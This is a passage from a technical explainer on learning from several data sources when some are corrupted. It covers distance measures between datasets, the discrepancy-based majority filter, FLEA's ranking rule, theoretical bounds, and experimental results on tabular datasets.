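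A different use of the median avoids the limit of one third. Minsker mentions an approach by Oliveira and Lerasle that uses the medians of empirical risks on separate parts of the data. A learner with several sources could likewise compute each model's empirical risk on every source and choose the model with the lowest median risk. For every model, the empirical risk on more than half of the sources is within s(m) of the true risk, so the median is too. The excess risk is then at most 2s(m) for any α below one half, the same bound as for training on one source known to be clean. With four corrupted sources out of ten, this bound is 0.040, compared with 0.064 for the filter. Unlike the filter's bound, it does not improve with more sources. A median over sources is also generally harder to minimise than the average over examples used in ordinary training.

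## How should the distance between two datasets be measured?

The majority filter can run with any distance between datasets, but its guarantee holds only if the distance meets two requirements, which Lampert calls convergence and protection. Convergence means that the distance between two clean datasets from the same distribution shrinks to zero as they grow, so that clean sources count as each other's neighbours. Protection means that if a dataset is close to a clean one, training on either gives models of similar quality. Without protection, a harmful dataset could pass the filter. Iofinova and colleagues add that convergence must be fast enough for datasets of realistic size.

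### Distances that fall short

Most familiar distances meet at most one of the requirements:

| Distance | What it measures | Convergence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff | How far the most isolated record of either dataset lies from the nearest record of the other | Only if measurements are bounded | No |
| Average Euclidean | The average distance between a record of one dataset and a record of the other | No | No |
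| Kullback–Leibler divergence | The average logarithm of the ratio between a record's probabilities under the two distributions | No, often infinite | Yes |
| Total variation | The largest difference in the share of records that fall into any one set | Not for continuous measurements | Yes |
| Wasserstein | The least average distance by which records must move to turn one dataset into the other | Very slow with many measurements | No |
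| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | The largest difference between the averages of any function from a family of smooth functions | Yes | No |
| Student's t-test | The difference between two averages, relative to chance variation | No, but stays within known limits | No |

The Hausdorff distance ignores how often each record occurs. Suppose all patients have the same reading, and 90 percent need follow-up in the clean file but only 10 percent in the altered one. Both files contain the same two kinds of record, so the distance between them is zero, but models trained on them give opposite answers. A single patient with an extreme reading can also make the distance between two clean files large.

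Average Euclidean distance fails even in a simple case, because it can make a forged dataset closer to clean datasets than they are to each other. If clean readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two clean datasets have an average distance of about 1/3, however large they are. A forged dataset in which every reading is 0.5 has an average distance of only 1/4 from a clean one.

Total variation protects the learner because the records that a model gets wrong form one of the sets it compares, so no model's error can differ between two datasets by more than their total variation. But the measured distance may not shrink as records are added, even when both datasets are clean. Two clean hospitals that measure blood pressure precisely enough will have no record in common, so the set of all records from one hospital contains 100 percent of its data and none of the other's. The distance then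 stays at its maximum for any number of records. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) cites a proof by Devroye and Györfi that a better method of estimation doesn't solve this, because for every method of estimating a distribution from samples, there is some distribution on which the error in total variation stays above 1/4. Rounding the measurements helps only when each record has few of them, since twenty yes-or-no measurements already allow more than a million combinations.

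A small Kullback–Leibler divergence implies a small total variation, so it also protects the learner. But the divergence is infinite whenever one dataset contains a record that has probability zero under the other. More refined estimates can converge arbitrarily slowly. Konstantinov and Lampert also call such measures "overly strict", because they don't take into account how the learner will use the data.

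The Wasserstein distance does converge, but the rate depends on the number of measurements. With ten measurements, the rate can be as slow as m^(−1/10), so halving the distance between clean datasets can take about a thousand times as many records. At the usual rate of 1/√m, four times as many would be enough. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes that the rate improves when the data occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space, as can happen when many of the measurements depend on each other.

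A small Wasserstein distance also fails to protect the learner, because moving a record slightly can push it across a model's decision boundary. Suppose half of all patients have a reading of 0.49 and need no follow-up, and the other half have a reading of 0.51 and do need it. An intruder swaps the two readings. Moving every record by 0.02 undoes the swap, so the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.02, but a threshold model trained on the altered data misclassifies every patient.

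MMD converges at the rate 1/√m for any number of measurements. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, adds that it takes less computation than the Wasserstein distance. However, MMD can miss the forgery because it relies on smooth functions, which barely change between 0.49 and 0.51. The family of functions depends on a kernel, a formula for how similar two records are. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 for the readings, and no similarity between records with different labels, the MMD between the clean and forged distributions is about 0.014. This is less than the distance of about 0.03 that typically arises by chance between two clean samples of 1,000 records. A narrower kernel would expose this forgery, but any fixed kernel would miss the same kind of forgery if the readings were close enough together.

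MMD can still be the right choice for a much narrower task than protecting a classifier against arbitrary changes. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) uses it with several sources, some of them corrupted, to estimate how common each class is in a new, unlabelled population. The method assumes that the uncorrupted sources differ from this population only in their class proportions.

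The t-test does not converge. It divides the difference between two averages by the variation expected from chance, and for clean datasets both shrink at the same rate, so the ratio stays about the same size however many records there are. A fixed threshold could allow for this, but the test is also the easiest to defeat. If half of the patients need follow-up and an intruder flips every label, the average of each measurement and the share of patients labeled as needing follow-up stay the same, so a t-test on any column finds no difference.

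### Why discrepancy works

Discrepancy meets both requirements. It is the largest difference between a model's error on one dataset and its error on the other, over all models in H. It converges because two clean datasets are at most 2s(m) apart, as the filter's proof showed.

Protection takes one line. Let S be a clean dataset and S′ a dataset within θ of it. Let h and h′ be the models with the lowest empirical risk on S and S′, and write R̂ and R̂′ for the empirical risks on the two datasets. Then

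R̂(h′) ≤ R̂′(h′) + θ ≤ R̂′(h) + θ ≤ R̂(h) + 2θ.

The outer inequalities follow from the distance between the datasets, and the middle one holds because h′ is the best model on S′. Training on the other dataset therefore raises error on the clean one by at most 2θ. The two models need not be similar in any other way.

Discrepancy works where total variation fails because it compares datasets on far fewer sets of records. Total variation considers any set, including one made to fit a single hospital's file, while discrepancy considers only the sets that a model in H can get wrong. For a class such as linear classifiers, these sets are limited enough that clean datasets agree on all of them without needing very many records.

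Chandrasekaran and colleagues use "discrepancy" for a different measure, the largest difference between two datasets in how often a pair of models disagree with each other. It needs no labels, which suits a learner whose new data are unlabelled. In the majority filter, it could not detect false labels, because the distance between a file and a copy with every label flipped would be zero.

### Computing discrepancy by flipping labels

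Computing discrepancy looks like a search through every model in H, but for two-class problems the label-flipping method mentioned earlier reduces it to ordinary training. Take two datasets of equal size on which a model h has errors R̂₁(h) and R̂₂(h). Flip every label in the first dataset. Each record that h got right is now wrong and vice versa, so the error becomes 1 − R̂₁(h). Then merge the flipped dataset with the second one. The error of h on the merged data is

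E(h) = ½(1 − R̂₁(h)) + ½R̂₂(h), which gives R̂₁(h) − R̂₂(h) = 1 − 2E(h).

The model with the smallest error on the merged data is therefore the one for which R̂₁(h) − R̂₂(h) is largest.

Discrepancy also counts differences in the other direction, where the second error is the larger one. These take care of themselves if H is closed under negation, meaning that for every model it also contains the model that gives the opposite answer to every input. Negating a model turns its errors into 1 − R̂₁(h) and 1 − R̂₂(h), which reverses the sign of their difference. The largest difference is then also the largest absolute difference, so

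discrepancy = 1 − 2 × the smallest achievable error on the merged data.

Linear classifiers have this property because reversing the sign of all the weights reverses the answers. For a class without it, the learner can flip each dataset in turn and take the larger result.

Here is a case small enough to check by hand. Two hospitals have four patients each, with readings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a label of 1 means "follow-up":

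| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean hospital | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Altered hospital | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean hospital, labels flipped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let H contain every model that splits the readings at some threshold, with either answer on either side. The merged data consist of the last two rows. The best model assigns 1 to readings up to 2 and 0 to the rest. It makes two mistakes in eight, so the discrepancy is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The direct calculation gives the same value. The rule "follow-up from 3 upwards" makes no mistakes at the clean hospital and two out of four at the altered one, so its error rates differ by 0.5.

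The formula can underestimate the discrepancy if H is not closed under negation. For example, if we remove the models that assign 1 to low readings and 0 to high ones, the smallest error on the merged data rises to one half, and the formula gives a discrepancy of zero. The true value is still 0.5, because "follow-up from 3 upwards" remains in H.

If two datasets are identical, every record in the merged data appears once with each label, so every model has an error of exactly 50 percent and the discrepancy is zero. With the five hospitals' threshold of 0.10, two files count as neighbours if no model gets below 45 percent error on the merged data. If the files differ in size, the learner can weight the records so that each file contributes half of the error, as FLEA does.

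### When training misses the best model

The formula uses the smallest achievable error, which is NP-hard to find for linear classifiers. This means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Even a rough estimate of the discrepancy can be infeasible to compute. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that, even when a simple rule of the form "this and this and this" labels almost all the examples correctly, it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on even slightly more than half of them. Such a rule is itself a linear classifier, so if merged data had this form, the true discrepancy would be close to 1, while a practical search might return a value close to 0. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) shows that searching among other kinds of classifier would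 not solve the problem in general either, assuming that a certain logic problem is hard.

These results concern the worst case, and real files may be much easier. Iofinova and colleagues train a logistic regression on the merged data, minimising a smooth penalty instead of the number of mistakes. They then count the mistakes the classifier makes on each dataset and take the difference.

An imperfect search can only make the estimate too small. Whatever model the search finds, that model's errors really do differ by the estimated amount between the two datasets, so the true discrepancy is at least as large. A large estimate therefore proves that the datasets differ, but they may also differ when the estimate is small.

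A poor search therefore never makes the majority filter reject a clean source, since underestimated distances can only add neighbours, but it can make the filter keep a corrupted one. Hospital E's file lies about 0.40 from the clean ones, which corresponds to a smallest merged error of 0.30. If the search finds only a model with an error of 0.46, the estimated distance is 0.08 and the filter keeps E. The bound of 3s(m) on the gap between a model's risk on a kept file and its true risk then no longer holds. In FLEA, which ranks sources instead of applying a threshold, a corrupted source whose distance is underestimated can also take a clean one's place.

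### Harm that overall error does not reveal

Discrepancy responds only to changes in a model's error across the whole dataset. It can therefore miss large changes in fairness between groups of people, because these may barely affect that error. It can also miss a hidden trigger that makes a model fail only on specially marked inputs.

Suppose 40 of a hospital's 1,000 patients belong to a minority, and a model recommends follow-up for 50 percent of the other patients but only 10 percent of the minority, or 4 of the 40. An intruder rewrites the measurements of 16 of the other minority patients so that the model recommends follow-up for 20 of the 40. On the altered file, the model appears to treat both groups alike. Because the intruder rewrote only 1.6 percent of the records, no model's error can have changed by more than 0.016, and the file would almost certainly pass with a threshold of 0.10.

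If hospitals D and E are both altered like this and the filter keeps all five, the merged data contain 200 minority patients, and the model recommends follow-up for 52 of them. The apparent gap between the groups is 24 percentage points instead of the true 40. A fairness-aware learner, which tries to reduce this gap during training, would use the wrong figure.

FLEA was built for this problem. It measures fairness by demographic parity, which asks a model to give a positive answer equally often in each group. Let Γ(h) be the share of positive answers that h gives in one group minus the share in the other, measured on a given dataset. The disparity between two datasets is then

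the largest value of |Γ₁(h) − Γ₂(h)| over all models h in H.

In the example, the disparity between the original and altered files is at least 0.40. Changing only the record of who belongs to which group also affects disparity, but it has no effect on discrepancy if group membership is not among the model's inputs.

The learner can estimate disparity by training a classifier too. The learner trains it to answer "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second in one dataset, and the reverse in the other. The resulting model is as unfair as possible in opposite directions on the two datasets. If each group in each dataset carries a quarter of the weight and H is closed under negation, disparity equals 2 − 4 × the smallest weighted error. Disparity is therefore at most 2, which it reaches when a model completely favours one group in the first dataset and the other group in the second.

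FLEA's third measure, disbalance, is the difference between two datasets in the share of records that belong to a given group. If an intruder deletes half of the minority's records at random, the rates within the group stay roughly the same, so disparity stays low, but disbalance rises.

The proof needs disbalance because fairness on merged data is not the average of fairness on the separate files. Suppose four clean hospitals have 40 minority patients each and a corrupted one reports 600. The corrupted hospital is one source in five, but it supplies 79 percent of the minority records in the merged data. Any distortion of the minority's rates in its file therefore has almost four times the weight it would have if the five hospitals counted equally. Iofinova and colleagues call disbalance a technical requirement, and leaving it out made little difference in their experiments.

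FLEA adds the three measures, so a large value of any one of them makes the total large. This requires training a second classifier for every pair of sources. It also introduces more chance variation, because the accuracy of a disparity estimate depends on the size of the smaller group. With 40 minority patients in 1,000 records, the chance error is roughly that of a 40-record sample, about five times that of a 1,000-record sample. The fairness guarantee covers only demographic parity. FLEA can run alongside learners that use another definition of fairness, such as equal rates of correct positive answers, but extending the guarantee to that definition would require a new distance built for it.

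### A filter built for one class of models

Discrepancy also depends on the hypothesis class H. Adding models to H cannot reduce the largest difference in error and may increase it, so two datasets that are close for a small class may be far apart for a larger one.

Suppose a measurement takes the values 1 to 100 equally often, and the correct label is 0 for odd values and 1 for even ones. An intruder flips every label. Threshold models can hardly do better than guessing on either the clean or the forged file: the best has an error of 49 percent on one and 51 percent on the other. The discrepancy for these models is only 0.02, and training on the forged file barely increases their error. A decision tree with enough branches can treat each value separately, so it could learn either the clean or the forged labels perfectly, and the discrepancy for such trees is 1. A filter based on threshold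 models would accept the forged file, and a tree trained on that file alone would mislabel every value.

The opposite mistake is to measure distance with a class that is too rich. If a model can memorise any set of labels and no two records have the same measurements, it will fit the flipped and merged data without error. The discrepancy is then in effect total variation again: it equals 1 for every pair of files, clean or not, and the filter keeps nothing. The class must contain the models the learner will train but be small enough, for the amount of data, that clean sources look alike.

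When the final model is non-linear, Iofinova and colleagues suggest still computing the distances with linear classifiers. They then train gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, on the sources that the filter keeps. This saves computing time and avoids the need for larger sources. They report that this combination works well in practice, but their guarantee does not cover it.

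### Filtering once for several learners

A data provider may want to filter a collection once and release it to many users, who will train different models. If the provider measures distance by discrepancy, the cautious choice is a class that contains all of those models, because datasets that are close for a large class are also close for every smaller class inside it. But clean sources are also further apart with a larger class, so the provider needs a higher threshold or more data per source.

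Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, study a version of this problem in which the filter removes individual examples from one dataset instead of whole sources. They judge a filter by how well the worst learner in a given set does on the filtered data. For estimating an average, they construct a case in which some filter gives the best learner an error of order ε², where ε is the corrupted share of the examples, but every filter leaves at least one learner with an error that does not shrink with ε. This happens because some of the learners are badly suited to the data, so a useful guarantee has to depend on which learners the provider wants to protect.

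Minchev and colleagues also measured the "price" of sharing a filter, which is the average relative increase in learners' risk compared with using a filter tuned for each learner separately. With random label errors in 30 percent of the examples, their standard filter produced an increase of 1.2 percent for pairs of learners and 1.4 percent for the full set on Adult, a dataset of census records. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the increases were 1.5 and 2.2 percent. An increase of 2.2 percent would raise an error rate of 33 percent to about 33.7 percent. The increase was larger when the learners were more varied, but it depended only weakly on the size of the dataset. Since filtering costs more for larger datasets, they argue that users of large datasets can gain by sharing one filter and its cost.

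Learners can differ in their goals as well as their methods. In another experiment, on bank fraud data, seven learners trained the same kind of model but gave different weight to fairness relative to accuracy. The price again grew as the set of learners became more varied.

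## How close is close enough, and how much data must each source hold?

The majority filter needs a value for its threshold θ. The distances between the five hospitals from the earlier example show what happens when θ is too low or too high:

| θ | Hospitals kept |
|---|---|
| 0.035 | none |
| 0.045 | A |
| 0.10 | A, B, C |
| 0.30 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.50 | all five |

At a threshold of 0.035, A and B have only each other as neighbours, but a hospital needs two. At 0.045, A has two neighbours, but B and C have only A. At 0.30, D's garbled file counts as a neighbour of all three clean ones, and at 0.50 the learner pools everything again.

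A threshold that is too low mostly wastes clean data. A corrupted source still needs a clean neighbour to get in, so its file can misstate a model's risk by at most θ + s(m), and a low θ keeps that small. A threshold that is too high does harm, because the same limit grows with θ. For any θ of at least 2s(m), the earlier proof gives an excess risk of at most

2s(km) + 2α(θ + s(m)).

With two corrupted hospitals in five, raising θ from 0.10 to 0.30 adds 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16 to this bound. The best θ is therefore the lowest one that still covers the chance differences between clean datasets. The learner can't measure those differences directly, because it doesn't know which datasets are clean.

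### The threshold that theory gives

Konstantinov and colleagues' proof sets θ at 2s(m), which leaves the learner to work out a number for s(m). When Iofinova and colleagues ran this filter for comparison with FLEA, they used the threshold

t = √((8d · ln(2em/d) + 8 · ln(8N/δ)) / m).

As before, m is the number of examples per source, N is the number of sources, and d is the VC dimension, which for linear classifiers is one more than the number of measurements per record. The constant e is about 2.718. Iofinova and colleagues set δ, the allowed probability of failure, to 0.1.

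Two of their datasets show how much depends on m. One holds 1,000 German credit records. With 80 percent of them used for training and split among five sources, each source has 160. The other is the census dataset Adult, which gives each of five sources about 7,814 records. For d = 10, chosen here for illustration, the thresholds are

m = 160: t = √((357 + 48)/160) ≈ 1.6

m = 7,814: t = √((668 + 48)/7,814) ≈ 0.30.

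Discrepancy is a difference between two error rates, so it never exceeds 1. With a threshold of 1.6, every source is therefore a neighbour of every other, and the filter keeps even a file in which an intruder has flipped every label. A threshold of 0.30 would reject hospital E, whose discrepancy from the clean files is about 0.40, but would still keep hospital D, whose discrepancy is about 0.25.

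The threshold falls slowly as the sources grow, and it is higher for a richer class (N = 5, δ = 0.1):

| Examples per source | d = 10 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.59 | 2.73 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| 7,814 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

With d = 10, the filter can't reject anything until each source has about 500 examples. The hospitals' threshold of 0.10 was invented for the example, and the formula would give that value only if each hospital had about 91,000 records. With the 1,000 records each one has, the threshold is 0.74, and the filter keeps both D and E.

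The number of sources and the confidence level have little effect on the threshold because both appear only inside a logarithm. With 7,814 examples, going from 5 sources to 51 raises the threshold from 0.303 to 0.307.

The constants in the error bound strongly affect whether the filter can reject anything. Iofinova and colleagues report that only Adult gave a threshold substantially below 1, so the filter could have a real effect only on that dataset. They prove FLEA's own guarantee with a slightly different bound on the estimation error. With that bound in the rule θ = 2s(m), the threshold for the Adult sources would be 1.13 instead of 0.30, and the filter could reject nothing there either. Such bounds have to hold for every distribution and every model in the class at once, so they usually overstate how far apart real clean datasets are.

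### FLEA's alternative: ranking the sources

FLEA doesn't need to know how far apart clean datasets should be, because it compares the sources' distances with one another. It has a single parameter β, a share between 0 and 1, and it selects sources in two steps:

1. For each source i, list its distances to all N sources in increasing order, including the zero distance to itself. The number at position βN is the β-quantile of the list. Call it qᵢ.
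2. Take the β-quantile of q₁, …, q_N as the cut-off, and keep every source whose q does not exceed it.

A source has a small q if it is close to a large enough share of the sources. For the hospitals, with discrepancy as the only distance, three values of β give these results:

| | Distances in order | q for β = 0.4 | q for β = 0.6 | q for β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.03, 0.04, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
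| B | 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.26, 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| C | 0, 0.04, 0.05, 0.24, 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| D | 0, 0.24, 0.25, 0.26, 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| E | 0, 0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Cut-off | | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Kept | | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |

With β = 0.8, the rule uses each hospital's fourth-smallest distance. A clean hospital has only three small distances, counting the zero distance to itself, so its fourth is to a corrupted file and no longer distinguishes the hospital from D. The rule also has to keep at least four hospitals when only three are clean. For both reasons, β must not exceed the clean share, k/N, where k is the number of clean sources.

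The choice β = 0.4 fails when D and E are altered alike and lie 0.02 apart, although it looks harmless in the table. Both then have a q of 0.02, the smallest of all, and the rule keeps only these two corrupted hospitals. To prevent this, βN must exceed the number of corrupted sources, so that they cannot fill the first βN positions in the list by themselves. The learner doesn't know this number, but it is less than half of N, so any β above one half is high enough.

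Iofinova and colleagues recommend setting β to the smallest value that meets both conditions whatever k is, which is 1/2 + 1/(2N) for odd N and 1/2 + 1/N for even N. These values correspond to three sources out of five, four out of six and 26 out of 51. A learner who is sure that at most ten of 51 sources are corrupted could use 41/51 instead and keep more data.

With discrepancy as the distance, the quantile rule gives every kept source the same guarantee as a threshold of 2s(m), without requiring s(m) to be calculated. Each clean source has k distances of at most 2s(m), so its q is at most 2s(m). At least k sources therefore have a q of at most 2s(m), so the cut-off is also at most 2s(m). A kept source then has at least βN datasets within 2s(m), counting itself. There are too few corrupted sources for all of these datasets to be corrupted, so at least one is clean, and the kept source's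 estimate of any model's risk is off by at most 3s(m), as in the earlier proof. When β is just over one half, q is also the radius of the ball that Hsu and Sabato draw around each estimate.

### Which rule to use

The fixed threshold depends on constants that are hard to get right, and with small sources those constants make it useless. The quantile rule adapts to the data. If clean sources of 160 records lie 0.25 apart by chance and a corrupted one lies 0.60 from them, ranking the distances still separates the corrupted source from the clean ones. In Iofinova and colleagues' experiments, the quantile rule did much better than the fixed threshold.

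FLEA discards clean data, because it drops nearly half of the sources even when all are clean. If five of 51 sources are corrupted, FLEA trains on about 26 sources instead of the 46 clean ones. If s(n) falls as 1/√n, that raises the estimation error by a factor of √(46/26), or about 1.33. The factor can't exceed √2, because FLEA always keeps more than half of the sources.

FLEA's proved guarantee is also weaker because its error bound doesn't shrink as the number of sources grows. For large enough sources, the bound is of order 1/√m. FLEA keeps only some of the clean sources and chooses them based on their data, so its proof can't use the smaller term s(km) that appears in the majority filter's bound.

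The two rules also differ when there is no majority. If all five hospitals are far from one another, a fixed threshold leaves the trusted set empty, which at least warns the learner, while the quantile rule still returns three hospitals.

### Why more sources cannot replace larger ones

No choice of threshold removes the need for large sources. Konstantinov and colleagues prove a lower bound for every possible learner, including those that don't filter at all. The bound needs only the same weak condition on the hypothesis class as the theorem against merging. For any N and m and any fixed set of corrupted sources, there is a distribution on which some model makes no errors, and an adversary under which

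R(learned model) > α/(8m) with probability greater than 1/20.

The number of sources does not appear in the bound. The proof again uses a common and a rare kind of patient, and two models that disagree only about the rare kind. This time the rare kind has probability α/(2m), so most hospitals never see such a patient. With 1,000 records per hospital and α = 0.4, that is one patient in 5,000, or on average one record across all five original files.

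Suppose this record is at hospital B. The intruder copies B's entire file to D, changes that one patient's label, and fills E's file with common patients, correctly labelled. The learner now has two files that are identical except for one label. If the other model were the true one, B and D would swap roles and the learner would receive the same five files, so it has to guess. The majority among hospitals that settled the earlier example cannot help here because the other hospitals have no record of such a patient.

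Adding hospitals of the same size doesn't change this. With 5,000 hospitals, 2,000 of them corrupted, the 3,000 clean ones would hold about 600 records of the rare patient between them. The adversary has more than enough files to copy each hospital that holds such a record and flip the label. Larger hospitals would help. If each held 100,000 records, every clean one would see about twenty such patients, and three clean hospitals would outvote two corrupted ones.

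For classes with a VC dimension of at least 2, Konstantinov and colleagues combine this result with the classic limit for learning from clean data. With probability greater than 1/64, the excess risk exceeds

√(d/(1280Nm)) + α/(16m).

The first term shrinks as sources join. The second term doesn't shrink if α stays the same, but it does if the number of corrupted sources stays the same, because α then falls as 1/N.

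### The gap between the bounds

These lower bounds are far below what the filter guarantees. For the five hospitals, α/(8m) is 0.00005, while the filter's general bound was 0.18. With 100 times as many records per source, the α-term in the lower bound also falls by a factor of 100, while the corresponding term in the filter's bound, which is of order α/√m, falls only by a factor of 10.

Part of the gap closes when noisy labels cause even the best model to make errors. Suppose all patients look alike, about half need follow-up, and each hospital has 100 records. A clean hospital will typically report 50 cases, give or take 5 by chance. If a tenth of hospitals are corrupted and each reports about five cases too many, none stands out, but together they shift the overall average by half a percentage point. Adding hospitals doesn't help, because the corrupted ones all err in the same direction.

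Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, made this argument exact. Take two coins whose chances of heads are

½(1 − α/√(2m)) and ½(1 + α/√(2m)).

For each coin, Qiao and Valiant construct a way of filling the corrupted sources so that the complete collection looks the same for both coins, even with infinitely many sources. They estimated probabilities, but the construction also applies to classification. If heads means "follow-up", the learner cannot tell which label is more common, and choosing the wrong one gives an excess risk of α/√(2m). In the example with 100 records and α = 0.1, that is 0.7 percentage points. With noisy labels, then, no learner can improve on the rate α/√m.

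What a learner can improve is the factor in front, which in the filter's bound includes √d. Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, prove that another way of removing sources achieves an excess risk of order

α√(ln(1/α)/m)

for α up to 0.4, without the factor √d. They call this optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The method needs a number of sources of order (d · ln(m/α) + ln(1/δ))/α², and for a general hypothesis class it comes without an efficient algorithm. They give an efficient one for classifiers that use a single measurement and answer "yes" on a limited number of intervals.

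These results don't settle the case where some model makes no errors, because the coin argument works only with noisy labels. Konstantinov and colleagues cite Qiao's stronger lower bound for that case, which is of order αd/m but applies only to specially constructed classes.

### Many small sources

Some learners have the opposite of the hospitals' problem, with many sources that each hold very little data. Qiao and Valiant give the example of a phone company that wants to learn which word people mean when they mistype. Millions of people supply data, but nobody types enough to answer the question alone, and a few may want to embarrass the company. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) describes the same situation in crowdsourcing. This literature calls each source's data a batch.

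A batch can be too small to judge by itself. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) measures the distance between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences in the probability of every value, which gives at most 2. Suppose people choose evenly among 1,000 words and each person supplies 50. An honest batch misses at least 950 of the words, so it lies at least 1.9 from the true distribution. Even a learner who knew that distribution could not tell an honest batch from an invented one by this distance. Comparing batches with each other also fails, because two honest batches have few words in common.

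The learner can detect much more by fixing a set of words, such as those that begin with a vowel, and measuring the share of each batch that falls into it. In most honest batches, this share is within a few multiples of 1/√m of the true one. Corrupted batches can shift the average noticeably only if many of them deviate on the same set in the same direction, or if fewer deviate by a lot. Either pattern can be detected across the whole collection, even when each batch looks normal on its own.

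Qiao and Valiant use this without removing any batches. For a given set of words, they count how many batches contain no word from the set, how many contain one, and so on up to m. If every batch were honest and came from the same distribution, these counts would follow a binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in m coin tosses. Corrupted batches can change at most a share α of the counts. The algorithm looks for a binomial distribution within about 2α of the observed one and takes the set's probability from it. When two coins differ slightly in their chance of heads, the distributions of their counts differ by about √m times as much. An error of order α in the counts therefore becomes an error of order α/√m in the probability.

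The algorithm repeats this for every possible set of words, then finds a distribution that fits all the answers. Its total error is of order α/√m, which matches the limit from the two coins. However, the proof requires α to be below 1/900, and the number of sets doubles with each added word, so twenty words have about a million sets. Chen, Li and Moitra's *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) reduced the running time, though it still grew faster than any polynomial.

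Jain and Orlitsky solved both problems by deleting batches. For a given set of words, their algorithm takes the median of the batches' shares as a stand-in for the true share. A batch gets a corruption score of zero if its share is within

3√(ln(6e/α)/m)

of the median, and otherwise the square of its distance from the median. Honest batches can have positive scores by chance, but with high probability their scores add up to no more than a known amount, κ. As long as the total for all batches is at least 20κ, the algorithm deletes one batch at random, with a probability proportional to its score. Honest batches account for at most a twentieth of the total, so each deleted batch is corrupted with a probability of at least 95 percent.

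To avoid going through every set, the algorithm looks for one on which the batches vary too much. If the average share of a set is p, honest batches should vary around it with a variance of about p(1 − p)/m, and corrupted batches with high scores push the variance above that. A known approximation method finds, in polynomial time, a set with at least 56 percent of the largest such discrepancy in variance. The algorithm deletes batches for that set, searches again, and stops when no suspicious set is left. It then pools the remaining batches. The error is of order

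α√(ln(1/α)/m)

if there are enough batches, and the proof covers any α up to 0.4.

The constants are a problem here too. The proved error bound includes a factor of 100, so with α = 0.4 and 1,000 examples per batch it is at least 1.2, when the largest possible error is 2. Jain and Orlitsky chose the algorithm's parameters using a small simulation rather than the proof. On simulated data with 200 possible values, the algorithm then did nearly as well as an estimator that was told which batches were corrupted, and it still gave good estimates with 49 percent of the batches corrupted. When they added more batches of the same size, the informed estimator's error kept falling but the algorithm's levelled off, as expected from the lower bound.

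Their 2020 method applies the same idea to classification. Instead of sets of words, it uses sets of labelled records defined by the models' answers, such as all patients for whom a model wrongly recommends follow-up. It deletes batches that distort the share of records falling in such a set, keeps at least a fraction 1 − α/6 of the clean sources, and trains on what remains.

Unlike the majority filter, these deletion methods need a value for α and many sources. With α = 0.1, d = 10, m = 50 and δ = 0.1, the required number of sources is about 6,400, before multiplying by a constant factor. A phone company has that many users, but a group of hospitals has too few members and must rely on more data from each one.

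## How well has filtering worked in experiments?

The most detailed test of filtering whole sources is Iofinova and colleagues' evaluation of FLEA, whose final version appeared in 2022. They measured both fairness and accuracy because FLEA is meant to protect both.

They used four collections of tabular records:

- Adult has 48,842 census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.
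- COMPAS has 6,171 records from the US criminal justice system, and the model predicts whether a defendant reoffends within two years.
- Drugs has 1,885 records of personal traits, and the model predicts cocaine use.
- German credit has 1,000 loan records, and the model predicts credit risk.

The researchers set aside 20 percent of each collection for testing and split the rest at random into equal sources, so the clean sources all have the same distribution. The main results are for five sources, two of them corrupted. A larger test used US census data from 2018, with one source of up to 10,000 records for each of 51 regions. Between 5 and 25 of these sources were corrupted.

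The model was a logistic regression with a penalty for treating men and women differently. Its fairness score was 100 minus the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of men and women who got a positive answer.

Iofinova and colleagues tried eleven manipulations of the corrupted sources:

- reversing the recorded gender, the label, or both (three manipulations)
- shuffling the genders among the records
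- copying the label over the gender, or the gender over the label (two)
- swapping in real records from other sources so that gender predicts the label perfectly
- filling the source with records that resemble a chosen person but carry the opposite label (two versions)
- picking one of these at random for each source
- changing nothing

Several of these could happen by accident, for example if a hospital's software mixed up the codes for men and women.

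Every combination was run ten times. The reported accuracy and fairness are each the worst over the eleven manipulations, so the two may come from different manipulations. The ceiling for comparison is an oracle, a learner that is told which sources are clean and trains only on those.

### Five sources, two of them corrupted

Each cell gives worst-case accuracy and then worst-case fairness, in percent:

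| | Adult | COMPAS | Drugs | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 66.2 / 77.6 | 63.1 / 78.9 | 60.0 / 72.3 | 58.0 / 78.7 |
| Threshold from theory | 69.3 / 77.6 | 63.1 / 78.9 | 60.0 / 72.3 | 58.0 / 78.7 |
| Vote of separate models | 69.9 / 90.9 | 64.9 / 87.1 | 61.0 / 66.8 | 61.9 / 62.3 |
| FLEA | 70.2 / 97.9 | 65.9 / 94.5 | 64.3 / 92.6 | 65.9 / 93.4 |
| Oracle | 70.3 / 98.2 | 66.2 / 96.2 | 64.4 / 93.6 | 67.3 / 94.4 |

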